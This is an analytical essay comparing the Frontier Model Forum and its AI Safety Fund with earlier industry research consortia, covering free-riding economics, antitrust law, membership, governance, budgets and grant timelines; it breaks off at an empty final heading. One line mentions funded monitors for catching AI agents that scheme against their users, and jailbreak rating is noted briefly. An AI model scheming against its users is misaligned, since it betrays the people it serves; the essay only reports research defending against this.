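# The Frontier Model Forum and its AI Safety Fund compared with earlier industry consortia

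## Industry research consortia and how to measure them

An industry research consortium is an organisation in which competing firms jointly pay for work that all of them may use. The American chip industry built two of the best known in the 1980s, the Semiconductor Research Corporation and SEMATECH. In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum (the Forum), a non-profit consortium, to work on the safety of the most advanced AI models. That October, the founders and several philanthropies announced the AI Safety Fund (the Fund), which makes grants to researchers outside the companies. To judge the Forum against other consortia, it helps to know why competitors pay for work together and why they often don't.

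### Why rivals pool research

Most of what a consortium pays for is precompetitive research, meaning research that is useful to a whole industry and that no firm expects to sell in competition with its rivals. For example, a better way to measure impurities in a silicon wafer helps every chipmaker, while a company will keep the layout of its next processor to itself. What counts as precompetitive changes, and firms disagree about it.

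Companies share research most obviously to save money, since five companies that need the same measurements would otherwise run the same experiments five times. A firm that pays for basic research alone also gets only part of the benefit, because engineers change jobs, suppliers serve several customers, and rivals take finished products apart. Some projects are too big for any one company's budget. The US Congress relied on this last point when it extended its cooperative research law in 1993. In findings reprinted in the U.S. Code (2022), it called cooperation between firms "often essential for successful technological innovation", though a legislature's findings in support of its own bill are weak evidence.

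Suppose a project costs $5 million and is worth $3 million to each of five firms. A firm that paid for it alone would lose $2 million, so none does. If all five split the bill, each pays $1 million and comes out $2 million ahead, for a net gain of $10 million across the industry.

Now suppose the results reach everybody, whether they paid or not.

| Firms that pay | Cost to each payer | Net gain to each payer | Net gain to each non-payer |
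|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 2.00 | n/a |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 5.00 | −2.00 | 3.00 |

If all five firms pay, each earns 2. If one drops out and the rest carry on, the firm that left earns 3. This is free-riding, or benefiting from jointly paid work without paying a share of it. The remaining four firms have the same incentive to leave, and so do the remaining three. Once only two are paying, neither gains by leaving, because the other won't go on alone and the project would end. So in theory two firms might end up paying for a project that benefits all five. But every firm would rather be one of the three that don't pay, and if each waits for others to step forward, the project may never happen.

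Research that can be funded in portions fares worse. Suppose each 1 spent yields a fifth of the full benefit, or 0.6 per firm. A firm that contributes 1 gets back only 0.6 from its own money, so it loses 0.4 whatever the other four do. No firm pays anything, and each forgoes the gain of 2 it would have had if all five had contributed 1.

Consortia have two standard defences against free-riding. One is a pledge under which no firm pays unless all of them do. A firm that withdraws then ends the project, so it stays because it gets 2 by staying and 0 by leaving. The other is to keep the results from non-members, at least for a while. This works only to the extent that the firms can keep the results secret, and firms that were good at keeping secrets would have had less reason to pool the work.

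### What changes when the product is safety

A safety project might have the same cost of 5 and total value of 15, but be worth only 0.8 to each of the five firms and 11 to people outside the industry, who would otherwise bear most of the harm from an accident. The firms together would value it at 4, less than it costs. Even if every firm kept its pledge to pay an equal share, each would pay 1 to gain 0.8, so the consortium would not fund the project.

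No membership rule fixes that. An outside funder, such as a government or a philanthropy, has to put in at least 1, or a law has to make the firms pay, so the Fund's mix of company and philanthropic money looks sensible. The firms' private benefit can also rise above 0.8, because an accident at one company damages trust in all of them and a visible safety effort may hold off regulation. The second motive needs some care, because a firm can get most of that benefit once the effort is visible, before anybody has used the results.

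A safety consortium also cannot use secrecy to prevent free-riding. A chipmaker loses nothing when non-members lack its consortium's manufacturing methods, but a safety consortium defeats its own purpose if it withholds a method from a careless developer outside it. The Forum's founders seem to have accepted this from the beginning. In Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the announcement that all four companies issued together, they promised a public library of solutions and spoke of benefiting the entire AI ecosystem. That is the right policy for safety, but it lets other developers benefit without contributing.

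Joint funding does not remove the disadvantage a developer faces when it is more cautious than its rivals. Much of that disadvantage is lost time, since a developer that spends two extra months on tests gives its rivals two months. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes AI developers as caught in a race to the bottom, a diagnosis it takes from a 2019 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues. In this account, all developers would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes that its own interest lies in defecting. Shared research can make the tests better and cheaper, perhaps shorter, but it does not stop a rival from skipping them. An agreement that everybody will wait would prevent that, but it is the kind of agreement that antitrust law treats most harshly.

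### What American antitrust law permits

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". A consortium is an agreement among competitors, so it starts out under some suspicion. Courts normally apply the per se rule to agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, condemning them without examining their actual effects or the reasons behind them. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The choice of standard often decides the case. A private plaintiff who wins can ordinarily collect three times its losses, and that risk can make company lawyers nervous even about a research venture that would probably survive in court.

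Congress responded with the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which covered joint research and development. In 1993 it extended the law to joint production and renamed it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA). A 2004 amendment added organisations that write technical standards. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's guide for firms, *Filing a Notification Under the NCRPA*, some of the law's protections are automatic. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, and a venture that wins its case may recover its legal fees.

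A research venture can limit its members' antitrust damages by notifying the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two federal antitrust enforcers, within 90 days of signing a written agreement. The notification names the venture's members and describes its aims, and the Department then publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. After that, a successful plaintiff can collect only its actual losses, plus interest and costs, for conduct within the scope of the notice. If customers prove that a venture cost them $10 million, the members owe about $10 million instead of $30 million. To keep the protection, the venture must report changes of membership or purpose within 90 days, which also leaves a public record of who belonged and when.

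None of this is an exemption. A court can still find a registered venture unlawful under the rule of reason. Congress also left a good deal of conduct outside the definition of a joint venture:

- exchanges of information about costs, prices or sales that the venture does not reasonably need
- agreements to divide a market
- most restrictions on what members make or sell outside the venture
- restrictions on members' other research, unless the venture needs them to protect proprietary information

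Conduct on this list loses the Act's protection but isn't automatically illegal. Ordinary antitrust law applies to it, and under that law market division and price-fixing are illegal per se.

The Act therefore covers some kinds of cooperation between AI developers well and others not at all. Felstead expects that joint design of protocols for red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and exchanges of technical benchmarks would qualify. But the rule-of-reason guarantee applies to firms "making or performing a contract", so it might not cover informal cooperation. The main gap is agreements to pause development. Felstead analyzes a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett for developers to stop work when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. A company that decides on its own to pause runs little risk, since there is no agreement to challenge. A contract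 that requires all the companies to pause when one model fails looks like a restriction of output, which courts ordinarily condemn per se. Making the commitments through a shared outside auditor gives the companies a better legal argument but no certainty. A pause required by statute does not violate antitrust law.

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging an industry-wide slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly endorsed it the same day. Six days later, paying subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four companies, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report. The plaintiffs allege that the rivals agreed to slow down together, which would leave subscribers with less for their money. They don't object to a company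 slowing down on its own.

The companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of firms that wanted both more safety regulation and an antitrust shield. Antitrust specialists are more open to cooperation but nearly as skeptical of an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, asked a panel of them about the issue for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". The panel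 was anonymous and the Chamber gave no vote counts, so the results are only a sample of expert opinion.

The two agencies issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. The guidelines wouldn't have helped much here. They offered research ventures a safe zone if at least three independent research efforts elsewhere could substitute for theirs, and Felstead doubts that leading AI developers could rely on such a threshold. Ordinary joint research is still fairly safe legally. The open dispute is over agreements about when to build and release models, which a consortium can avoid by sticking to tests and shared findings.

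### Four yardsticks

Consortia differ too much in size and purpose for their achievements to be compared directly. Comparing them on money, governance, membership and adoption is more workable.

Money needs a ratio, because a budget that would be generous for a small industry is a rounding error for a large one. Funding intensity is

**funding intensity = consortium's yearly budget ÷ members' combined yearly revenue in the relevant business**

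A consortium with a budget of $20 million whose members earn $40 billion from the relevant business has a funding intensity of 0.05%, or 50 cents for every $1,000 of sales. The main difficulty is deciding which sales count as relevant. Google earns most of its money from advertising, and including that revenue would make any AI safety budget look negligible, but counting only AI revenue means relying on estimates. The ratio also falls when members' sales grow, even if the consortium's spending stays the same. If a government or charity pays part of the budget, the members' own contributions should be reported separately, because the ratio otherwise overstates what the firms contribute.

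Governance covers whether members alone fill the board or outsiders also vote, who picks the research projects, and whether the body can compel members to act. Self-regulatory organisations are at the strong end, as industry bodies that set binding rules for their members and can discipline them. Most research consortia do not have this power and were not meant to have it.

Membership covers who may join and how much of the industry stays out. Its importance depends on what the consortium produces. Any consortium loses the dues of a company that stays out, whether that is a chipmaker outside a manufacturing consortium or an AI developer outside a safety consortium, but in the safety case an accident may also happen at the company that stayed out.

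Adoption is members' use of a consortium's output, and it has three levels. In a hypothetical example, a consortium publishes a test of whether an AI model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen.

- **Endorsed in public.** A member's executive praises the test in a blog post or signs a statement supporting it. This costs almost nothing.
- **Written into procedure.** A member adds the test to its frontier AI framework, the published policy in which a developer lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. Now staff have to run the test, and outsiders can notice if they don't.
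- **Shown to have changed a decision.** A model does badly on the test, and the developer delays the release or adds a safeguard that it had not planned. The system card, the report on tests, risks and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model, records the result and what followed from it.

A consortium can appear to meet the second grade without having influenced its members, often without anyone intending it. Consortium guidance frequently starts as a write-up of what members already do, so every member "follows" it on the day it appears. Comparing dates can reveal this. If a member's policy contained the practice before the consortium recommended it, the influence ran from the member to the consortium. Comparing members with other firms also helps, since a practice that non-members adopted at the same time probably had some other cause.

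A safety body exists to reach the third grade, but evidence of it will always be thin. Companies rarely disclose which releases they held back, let alone why. Antitrust law also limits the evidence, since the safest way to act on a shared test is for each company to decide alone, without telling its rivals what it plans to release or when. A lack of public evidence at this grade is therefore only weak evidence that nothing happened, though the evidence is stronger for a body whose members have every reason to publicise a success.

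Output counts are a poor measure of whether a consortium changes what its members do. The number of reports published or workshops held is easy to collect, but the consortium controls it completely and can raise it by splitting each report in two. One specification that every member builds to changes more than forty reports that no engineer reads. Even citations mostly measure whether other researchers noticed the work, not whether developers use it in their release processes. Members of a safety consortium also join partly to be seen making an effort, and publishing a report achieves that immediately, so a high count is to be expected whether or not members use the work.

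## The Frontier Model Forum: members, governance and budget

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum on July 26, 2023, before it had a charter, a budget or any staff. The first objective in their joint announcement was research to make frontier models safer and to allow independent, standardised testing. The companies also wanted to identify good practices, share knowledge with governments and academics, and support the use of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer. In October they hired Chris Meserole as executive director.

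The remit has narrowed since then and no longer includes climate or cancer. The Frontier Model Forum's website now lists three mandates: to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of frontier AI safety and security, and to help industry, government, academia and civil society share information. The Forum focuses on large-scale harm to the public, above all from advanced cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of its four workstreams (AI and biology, AI and cyberattacks, the security of AI systems, and frontier AI frameworks) deals with bias, copyright or job losses. The narrower remit is probably sensible for a small organisation, because rivals cooperate most easily on risks that none of them wants any part in, such as a model helping someone build a bioweapon.

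### Who can join and who has

Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and nobody has joined since. Meta's arrival was more surprising because it had launched the AI Alliance with IBM a few months earlier, and ITPro's *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's Google and Microsoft?* listed all four of the Forum's founders among that group's notable absentees. According to the Frontier Model Forum, both companies had to show that they were working towards or deploying frontier models and had a record of building safety measures into development.

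For membership purposes, a frontier model is a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A model released in December 2026 has to beat the models that were already in wide use in December 2025, but it can be worse than everything released since, so a developer almost a year behind the leaders could qualify. The comparison can use ordinary benchmarks or tests for dangerous capabilities, so a model that is unremarkable in general but unusually good at virology, for instance, might also qualify.

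The founders' 2023 definition was much narrower, covering models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Read literally, that excludes every model already on the market. The Forum says it deliberately made the new definition broad to bring in more companies that could contribute.

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, according to the Forum's *Membership* page. A cloud company that sells access to another company's model might therefore qualify without having a frontier model of its own.

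The safety test mostly concerns documents and procedures. An applicant must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and to society, publish its guidelines for assessing and reducing those risks, and support outside research, including third-party evaluations. It must also show that it reviews its models' safety throughout their life, through processes that "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment". A company can pass even if its reviews have never delayed anything, as long as its written procedures allow for a delay. The entry test therefore requires only the second grade of adoption, written procedure. None of the published criteria obliges a member to follow guidance that the Forum issues later.

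Members must also take part in workshops and commit to at least three years of financial support. The Forum drew up these rules for new members during its first year. The three-year commitment partly prevents free-riding, because a company can't join for a year, gain goodwill and leave, but companies that never join still pay nothing. If Amazon's and Meta's three years began when they joined, both will be free to stop paying in May 2027.

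That leaves six members in late 2026: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meserole (2026), in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, named the same six to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in June. In November the Forum published a method for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. Its announcement, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, included statements from executives at five members but none from Meta. That is weak evidence about Meta's membership, since the Forum's membership page lists the company with the other five.

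All six members are American companies. Non-members include DeepSeek in China, Mistral in France and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (the SpaceXAI of the subscribers' lawsuit). It isn't clear whether xAI ever applied. Because the capability bar is so low, its absence is more likely due to its safety record or a lack of interest than to the quality of its models.

A Chinese member is hard to imagine at present. In his testimony, Meserole treated DeepSeek mainly as a source of danger. He noted accusations that it had trained a model on the outputs of a stronger one without the developer's permission, a practice called adversarial distillation, and cited evidence that hackers had used DeepSeek in attacks.

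The Forum's membership also differs from the group of companies that made safety commitments with the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported in September 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a joint commitment to independent audits and internal controls. Nvidia and xAI are not Forum members, and Forum members Amazon and Microsoft were not among the reported signatories.

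### Who controls it

The Forum is legally a 501(c)(6) organisation, a category named after the paragraph of the US tax code that covers business leagues, chambers of commerce and trade associations. Such an organisation must serve the common interests of a line of business and can't pay out profits to the people or firms behind it. In return, it pays no federal income tax on its dues. Charities fall under a different paragraph, 501(c)(3), which lets donors deduct their gifts from their taxable income but tightly limits lobbying. A 501(c)(6) organisation can lobby without limit, and many exist mainly to do so.

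The Forum has a policy against lobbying, so it has given up the main freedom that its legal form offers. Its first tax return, which covers July 2023 to June 2024, is consistent with the policy. The return is a Form 990, a public form that US non-profits file every year, and the data site Siviq has republished it. The Forum answered yes to a question about whether its only lobbying costs were in-house and no higher than $2,000, which is compatible with no lobbying.

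According to the return, the Forum has one class of voting members, each of which appoints one director, and nobody else has the right to appoint any. In mid-2024 the five voting directors were Meserole and one person from each founding company. The company directors each worked about an hour a week for the Forum. The tax form defines an independent director narrowly, as one whom the organisation doesn't pay and who has no significant business dealings with it. The Forum therefore counted the four company employees as independent, but not Meserole, whose salary it paid.

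The board has since grown to cover all six members. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report* for 2024–2025 gives the directors' jobs:

| Company | Director's job title |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Anthropic | Head of Global Affairs |
| Google | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs, Google DeepMind |
| Meta | Director, AI Policy and Governance |
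| Microsoft | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer |
| OpenAI | Head of National Security Policy |

Four of the six directors have "policy" or "affairs" in their titles. Microsoft's director is in charge of responsible AI, which is closer to product decisions, and the Amazon director's title is too vague to classify. Nobody on the list leads safety research or model training, and no title suggests the authority to hold back a release. The companies seem to treat the Forum as part of their dealings with governments and the public. That suits an organisation that publishes guidance and briefs officials, but it is less suitable for one that hopes to change engineers' everyday work.

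Job titles are weak evidence, though. Technical staff take part below board level. Anthropic's head of public affairs, for example, credited security experts from across the member companies with writing the jailbreak method. A policy executive who believes in a safety test may also do more for it inside a company than a researcher could.

At launch, the Frontier Model Forum promised to set up an Advisory Board "over the coming months", with members from varied backgrounds who would help guide its strategy. The founders carried out the rest of the plan, which included governing documents, funding and a board of their own, but they seem never to have formed the Advisory Board. The Forum's account of its governance covers only the executive director and the board of member representatives, and the annual report names no advisers. The Forum's *Publications* page, whose entries run from the founding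 announcement to the summer of 2026, has no news of an Advisory Board either. If the Forum had recruited outsiders to show its openness, it would surely have announced them. Some outsiders can give their views, such as the external biosafety experts who join the Forum's regular working group on biology, but they have no formal say in what the Forum works on.

According to the tax return, the Forum requires directors to disclose financial interests and family ties every year under a conflict-of-interest policy. It had no whistleblower policy, and no accountant had audited its books. Neither gap is unusual for an organization with two employees, and the Forum may have filled both since.

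It is also unclear whether the Forum has ever filed a notice under the cooperative research law, which would spare its members triple damages if they lost an antitrust case. The Forum's account of its governance mentions no such notice. Other AI consortia do file, including MLCommons, which builds benchmarks for AI systems. PolicyRisk's *AI Alliance Adds Global Players, Ditches Others Quietly* (2026) reports that in late 2025 MLCommons notified the government of a batch of joining and departing members to keep its protection. (The alliance in that title is MLCommons, not the group that Meta and IBM launched.) Even if the Forum has filed, some legal questions remain, and in June 2026 Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on which security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law.

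### The budget

The Forum took in $2 million in FY2024 and $3 million in FY2025, according to its annual report. Its tax return for the year to June 2024 shows $2,001,096, of which $2,000,000 was membership dues and $1,096 was interest and miscellaneous income. Because the totals match, the annual report's FY2024 must be the year that ended in June 2024, which the tax return calls "FY 2023."

These totals fit a flat fee of $500,000 per member, from four companies in the first year and six in the second. The June 2024 balance sheet is also consistent with this, since it shows exactly $500,000 still owed to the Forum. A fee of that size is too small to keep any large developer out, but it does give each member some leverage, since the Forum would lose a sixth of its budget if one left.

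In the first year the dues came in faster than the Forum could spend them. It spent $1.03 million, about half its income, and kept the other $975,000. With a director who started in October 2023 and a first employee who started the following March, it could hardly have done otherwise. The largest costs were:

| Item, July 2023 to June 2024 | Cost |
|---|---|
| Pay of the executive director | $288,172 |
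| Legal fees | $202,278 |
| Advertising | $165,105 |
| Other salaries | $80,833 |
| Other outside services | $77,864 |
| Travel | $73,882 |
| All spending | $1,026,420 |

Legal fees and advertising together took more than a third of the money. The legal bill is unsurprising for a new body whose members are each other's main competitors. The advertising is harder to explain, and the return gives no detail. Conferences and meetings cost $3,953. The Forum made no grants that year because the Fund's money was separate and another non-profit managed it.

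The annual report splits each of the two years' spending into programmes, administration and development, which seems to mean recruiting members. One split is 55%, 42% and 3%, and the other is 61%, 35% and 4%. The first is almost certainly for FY2024, when the Forum was still setting itself up, which would put programme spending that year at about $565,000. The report has no total for spending in FY2025, but if the Forum spent all of its $3 million income, programmes received $1.83 million. An administrative share of 42% would look bad in an established organisation, but in a new one it mostly reflects fixed costs, because a director and an accountant cost much the same however many programmes there are.

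The later figures are harder to check because Siviq's copy of the accounts ends in June 2024 and the FY2025 revenue is a round number from the Forum itself. The latest annual letter came out on December 22, 2025, almost six months after the financial year closed. On the same timetable, figures for the year to June 2026 would come out in December 2026.

### Criticism of its independence

Critics attacked the Forum as self-regulation as soon as it launched. Harrison Dupré, in *OpenAI and Google Form New Group to Self-Regulate Their AI*, described it as an industry club, under the line "Because self-regulation always goes so well!" This criticism is partly mistaken, because the Forum doesn't regulate anybody. It publishes guidance that members can ignore, so it isn't a self-regulatory organisation in the usual sense. A better complaint is that a body with no power over its members can still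 make an industry look supervised, and legislators who think somebody is already dealing with a problem have less reason to act.

The founders had tried to head off this criticism. In their announcement they agreed that AI needed guardrails, described the Forum as "one vehicle" for work on safety, and promised to contribute to efforts by governments, the G7 group of rich democracies and the OECD, an intergovernmental policy organisation. When Amazon and Meta joined, the Forum went further, calling itself the only industry-supported body dedicated to the safety of frontier models. Meserole defended the Forum in 2026 by telling the House subcommittee that he had taken the job because the public would need trusted channels for learning what industry knew about its models. He said he would not advocate specific policies, in order to protect that trust.

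The rest of Meserole's testimony is a fair test of the claim, since part of it was plain information, some of it uncomfortable for the members. He told the subcommittee that the newest models' hacking skills were real but unsurprising. Early in 2025, researchers had predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, would reach 87% within about a year. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Anthropic's Mythos later scored 93%. He also said that hackers with links to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea were already using advanced AI agents.

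His recommendations were closer to advocacy. He urged action against adversarial distillation, asked for the antitrust guidance, and advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information instead of creating new ones. Each has a good security case, but each also benefits the companies that fund the Forum. Distillation lets competitors copy their models cheaply, guidance would lower their legal risk, and one of the existing channels is the Forum's own. Google could also speak for itself, since the vice president of its threat intelligence group was on the same panel of four (Hendrix, 2026, transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). The ban on lobbying usefully keeps the Forum out of fights over particular bills, but it doesn't make the Forum neutral.

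It also does not address the more basic objection that the companies pay all the dues and choose the board. The Advisory Board would have partly addressed that objection, since even advisers without a vote can resign in public.

The argument over self-regulation resumed in September 2026. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, in The Information, reported that the three companies were planning a new standards body without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported the plan alongside recent criticism from Bill Gates, who had said that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, who had criticised the idea of AI companies policing themselves. Neither man seems to have been talking about the Forum in particular, but Clegg was Meta's president of global affairs when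 it joined in 2024, and he supplied the company's statement welcoming the Forum as a place to share best practices. The plan is also awkward for the Forum because three of its four founders set about building a separate organisation to write common standards for testing models and reporting incidents.

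## The AI Safety Fund: donors, grants and administration

The Fund has more money than the Forum, whose income over its first two financial years was $5 million. The founders announced the Fund on October 25, 2023, as a programme of more than $10 million, and an outside non-profit, the Meridian Institute, initially ran it. Meridian ran out of money in 2025, and the Forum has managed the Fund itself since then.

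### The donors

Four of the eight donors are the Forum's founding companies. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page lists the others as the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Two of these four have ties to the founding companies. Eric Schmidt, who set up Schmidt Sciences with his wife Wendy, ran Google for a decade, and Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic. Amazon and Meta are not on the list. They joined the Forum seven months after the Fund's launch, and their dues go to the Forum.

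The Forum names the donors without saying how much each one gave. Three gifts do appear in other records, and each is for $1 million. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *Foundation awards $66.4 million to advance AI and data solutions* (2023) includes $1 million to the Meridian Institute for the Fund. Cause IQ, a site that compiles American non-profits' tax filings, shows the same amount from a Schmidt family fund to Meridian Prime, the Meridian affiliate that held the programme. OpenAI's non-profit arm gave $1 million in 2024, its largest grant that year, according to AllMind's *OpenAI Nonprofit Gave $7.5 Million in 2024 Before Restructuring*, a summary of a news report. (Cause IQ also lists $1 million to Meridian Prime from another charity, Founders Pledge, but as general support.)

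Eight gifts of $1 million would total $8 million, so at least one donor gave more. If the Fund totals $12 million and the records of three gifts are complete, the other five donors gave $9 million, an average of $1.8 million. OpenAI may also have paid in another year or through its commercial arm, which would lower the average. The records don't show whether the companies or the philanthropies paid for most of the Fund. This matters because safety research usually needs some money from outside the industry.

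### How much money there is

The Forum gives the total as "$10 million+" on the Fund's page and as $12 million in its annual report. The lower figure dates from the launch and is consistent with the higher one. Meridian's launch statement, as copied by the listings site Granted AI, called the money an "initial funding commitment", so donors may have added to it later. Interest may also explain some of the difference.

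The two rounds of grants account for about $9.2 million.

| Round | Recipients | Total | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2024 | 12 | $4.0 million | $333,000 |
| Second, November 2025 | 11 | just over $5.2 million | $473,000 |
| Both | 23 | $9.2 million | $400,000 |

That leaves up to $2.8 million. Some of it must have gone to Meridian for its work, but the Forum's annual report and announcements don't include the amount. If administration took 10% of the $12 million, about $1.6 million would remain, enough for three more grants of the second round's average size. If the fund's true total is close to $10 million, almost nothing would remain.

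In his letter at the front of the annual report, Meserole wrote that the Forum had allocated "more than $10m" through its partnership with the Fund. That is at least $800,000 more than the two rounds add up to. He may have included money set aside for later projects.

### One round of grants, from call to award

The first round had no open competition. In the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* (April 2024), Meridian explained that the money would go to "solicited grantees", researchers the Fund had approached to work on ways of testing frontier models for dangerous abilities. Meridian had said at the launch that a call for proposals would follow within a few months, but the first open call came out almost 13 months after the launch.

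The Fund then published three calls in quick succession. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity and its *RFP* (2024) on cybersecurity came out on the same day, and a further *RFP* (2024) on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, followed in December. (An RFP is a request for proposals.)

| Call | Opened | Proposals due | Budget per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | November 18, 2024 | January 20, 2025 | $350,000 to $600,000 |
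| Cybersecurity | November 18, 2024 | January 20, 2025 | $350,000 to $600,000 |
| AI agents and synthetic media | December 16, 2024 | January 31, 2025 | up to $500,000 |

Four of the six suggested topics in biosecurity were about measuring danger, including whether a model could help someone obtain a pathogen, or help hide that a weapon was being made from laboratories that unwittingly did part of the work. The other two were making a model forget hazardous knowledge and building safeguards that survive when users modify a downloaded model. In cybersecurity, the Fund wanted tests of whether models could find and exploit new vulnerabilities, and forecasts of how AI would change the number of attacks. The call on agents covered identity systems for agents, ways for people to supervise them, and hard-to-remove labels for AI-generated media.

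The cybersecurity call also asked for uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI. The Fund wanted the comparison groups to have ordinary tools, internet access or an expert coach. This demanding design is sensible because a model can seem very useful compared with no help at all, yet add little to what people can do with a search engine.

Academic labs, non-profits, independent researchers and companies with a social mission could apply for projects lasting up to a year. The Fund expected to support eight to ten projects across biosecurity and cybersecurity, which would cost between $2.8 million and $6 million at the stated grant sizes. Reviewers were to judge proposals on eight criteria, for which the Fund gave no weights: impact, feasibility, relevance, peer review, technical qualifications, ethics, equity and accessibility. Applicants without a track record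 could still receive a grant if their project was well defined, preferably with named advisers. Under accessibility, the Fund expected grantees to release their work openly unless they could show that doing so would be risky, as is often the case in biosecurity.

Two of the conditions were about independence. Applicants had to be eligible under the Fund's conflict-of-interest policy, a separate document that the calls did not summarise. The calls don't show how the Fund treated researchers who also did paid work for a donor company. That is the most likely conflict, because those companies hire many of the field's outside testers. The Fund also declared itself independent of its funders and promised that critical views of them would "not preclude research proposals from being awarded funds".

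The promise protects applicants' opinions, but the Fund still decided what they could study. It paid only for technical research, and none of its suggested topics covered the donors' own conduct, such as whether a company follows its published safety policy or releases models too early. A critic of OpenAI could get a grant to test OpenAI's model for dangerous capabilities, but a proposal to audit the company's decisions would have fallen outside all three calls.

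The AI Safety Fund received more than 100 proposals and funded 11, a success rate of under 11%. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published on December 11, 2025, describes the winning projects. They include monitors proposed by Apollo Research to catch AI agents that scheme against their users, work at the California Institute of Technology on detecting disguised biological threats, and a Morgan State University study comparing security staff who have AI tools with staff who don't. The average grant of $473,000 is almost exactly the midpoint of the range in the first two calls.

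Judging by their titles, about seven of the 11 projects measure what models can do or how easily people can misuse them, and three build monitoring or detection tools. No title mentions watermarks or other ways of authenticating media, although the Forum lists synthetic content among the round's subjects. The titles also don't mention making models forget hazardous knowledge or protecting open models from tampering. Two of the winners, SecureBio and Nemesys Insights, had used first-round funding to build tests of models' biological knowledge, so the reviewers had finished work to assess.

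### The ten-month wait

Biosecurity and cybersecurity applicants submitted their proposals by January 20, 2025. The Forum made the awards in November, and the recipients' names became public on December 11. Meridian's collapse explains part of the delay, but the Fund had announced no awards by May 12, when Meridian announced its closure sixteen weeks after the deadline. The Forum then took about another six months to make the awards.

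Other funders aim to be much faster. The Foresight Institute, a small non-profit funder of technology research, promises decisions within eight weeks of each quarterly deadline, according to *New funding category open in Foresight's AI safety grants*. The British government's AI Security Institute planned for a similar pace when it opened its Challenge Fund in March 2025. According to its *Grants* page, applicants get a first answer in two to four weeks, spend about two weeks on the full application and receive a decision four weeks later, for a total of eight to ten weeks. These are planned times, and the British grants are smaller, at £50,000 to £200,000. A funder that gives out half a million dollars at a time has reason to check more carefully, but that hardly justifies taking ten months.

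Delay harms this programme more than most because the Fund focuses on current models. In April 2024 Meridian wrote that it would fund only research on deployed versions of the most advanced general-purpose models. The cybersecurity and agents calls kept that focus, while the biosecurity call also allowed work on specialised tools for designing biological molecules. All three calls required work on frontier models, and the first two linked the term to the Forum's 12-month definition.

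Suppose an applicant in January 2025 planned to study the best model then on sale, and a better one came out in April 2025. The older model would stop counting as a frontier model in April 2026, once its successor had been in wide use for a year. A one-year project that started in November 2025 would then have seven months left.

Researchers can usually switch to a newer model, and a good set of test questions works on any model. Switching is harder in uplift studies, because their results describe people working with one particular model, and a team that changes models halfway through has to start recruiting again. An applicant also has to keep a team together for ten months without knowing whether the money will arrive, which is easier for a university than for a small non-profit.

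Even without a delay, research on deployed models starts after the developer has decided to release them. It can lead a developer to add a safeguard or test its next model differently, but it comes too late to prevent the release of the model studied. The Fund had a practical reason for the rule, since outsiders can't study an unreleased model unless its developer gives them access. But the donors were the companies that could have given that access, and the calls offered money without any special access.

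### From Meridian to the Forum

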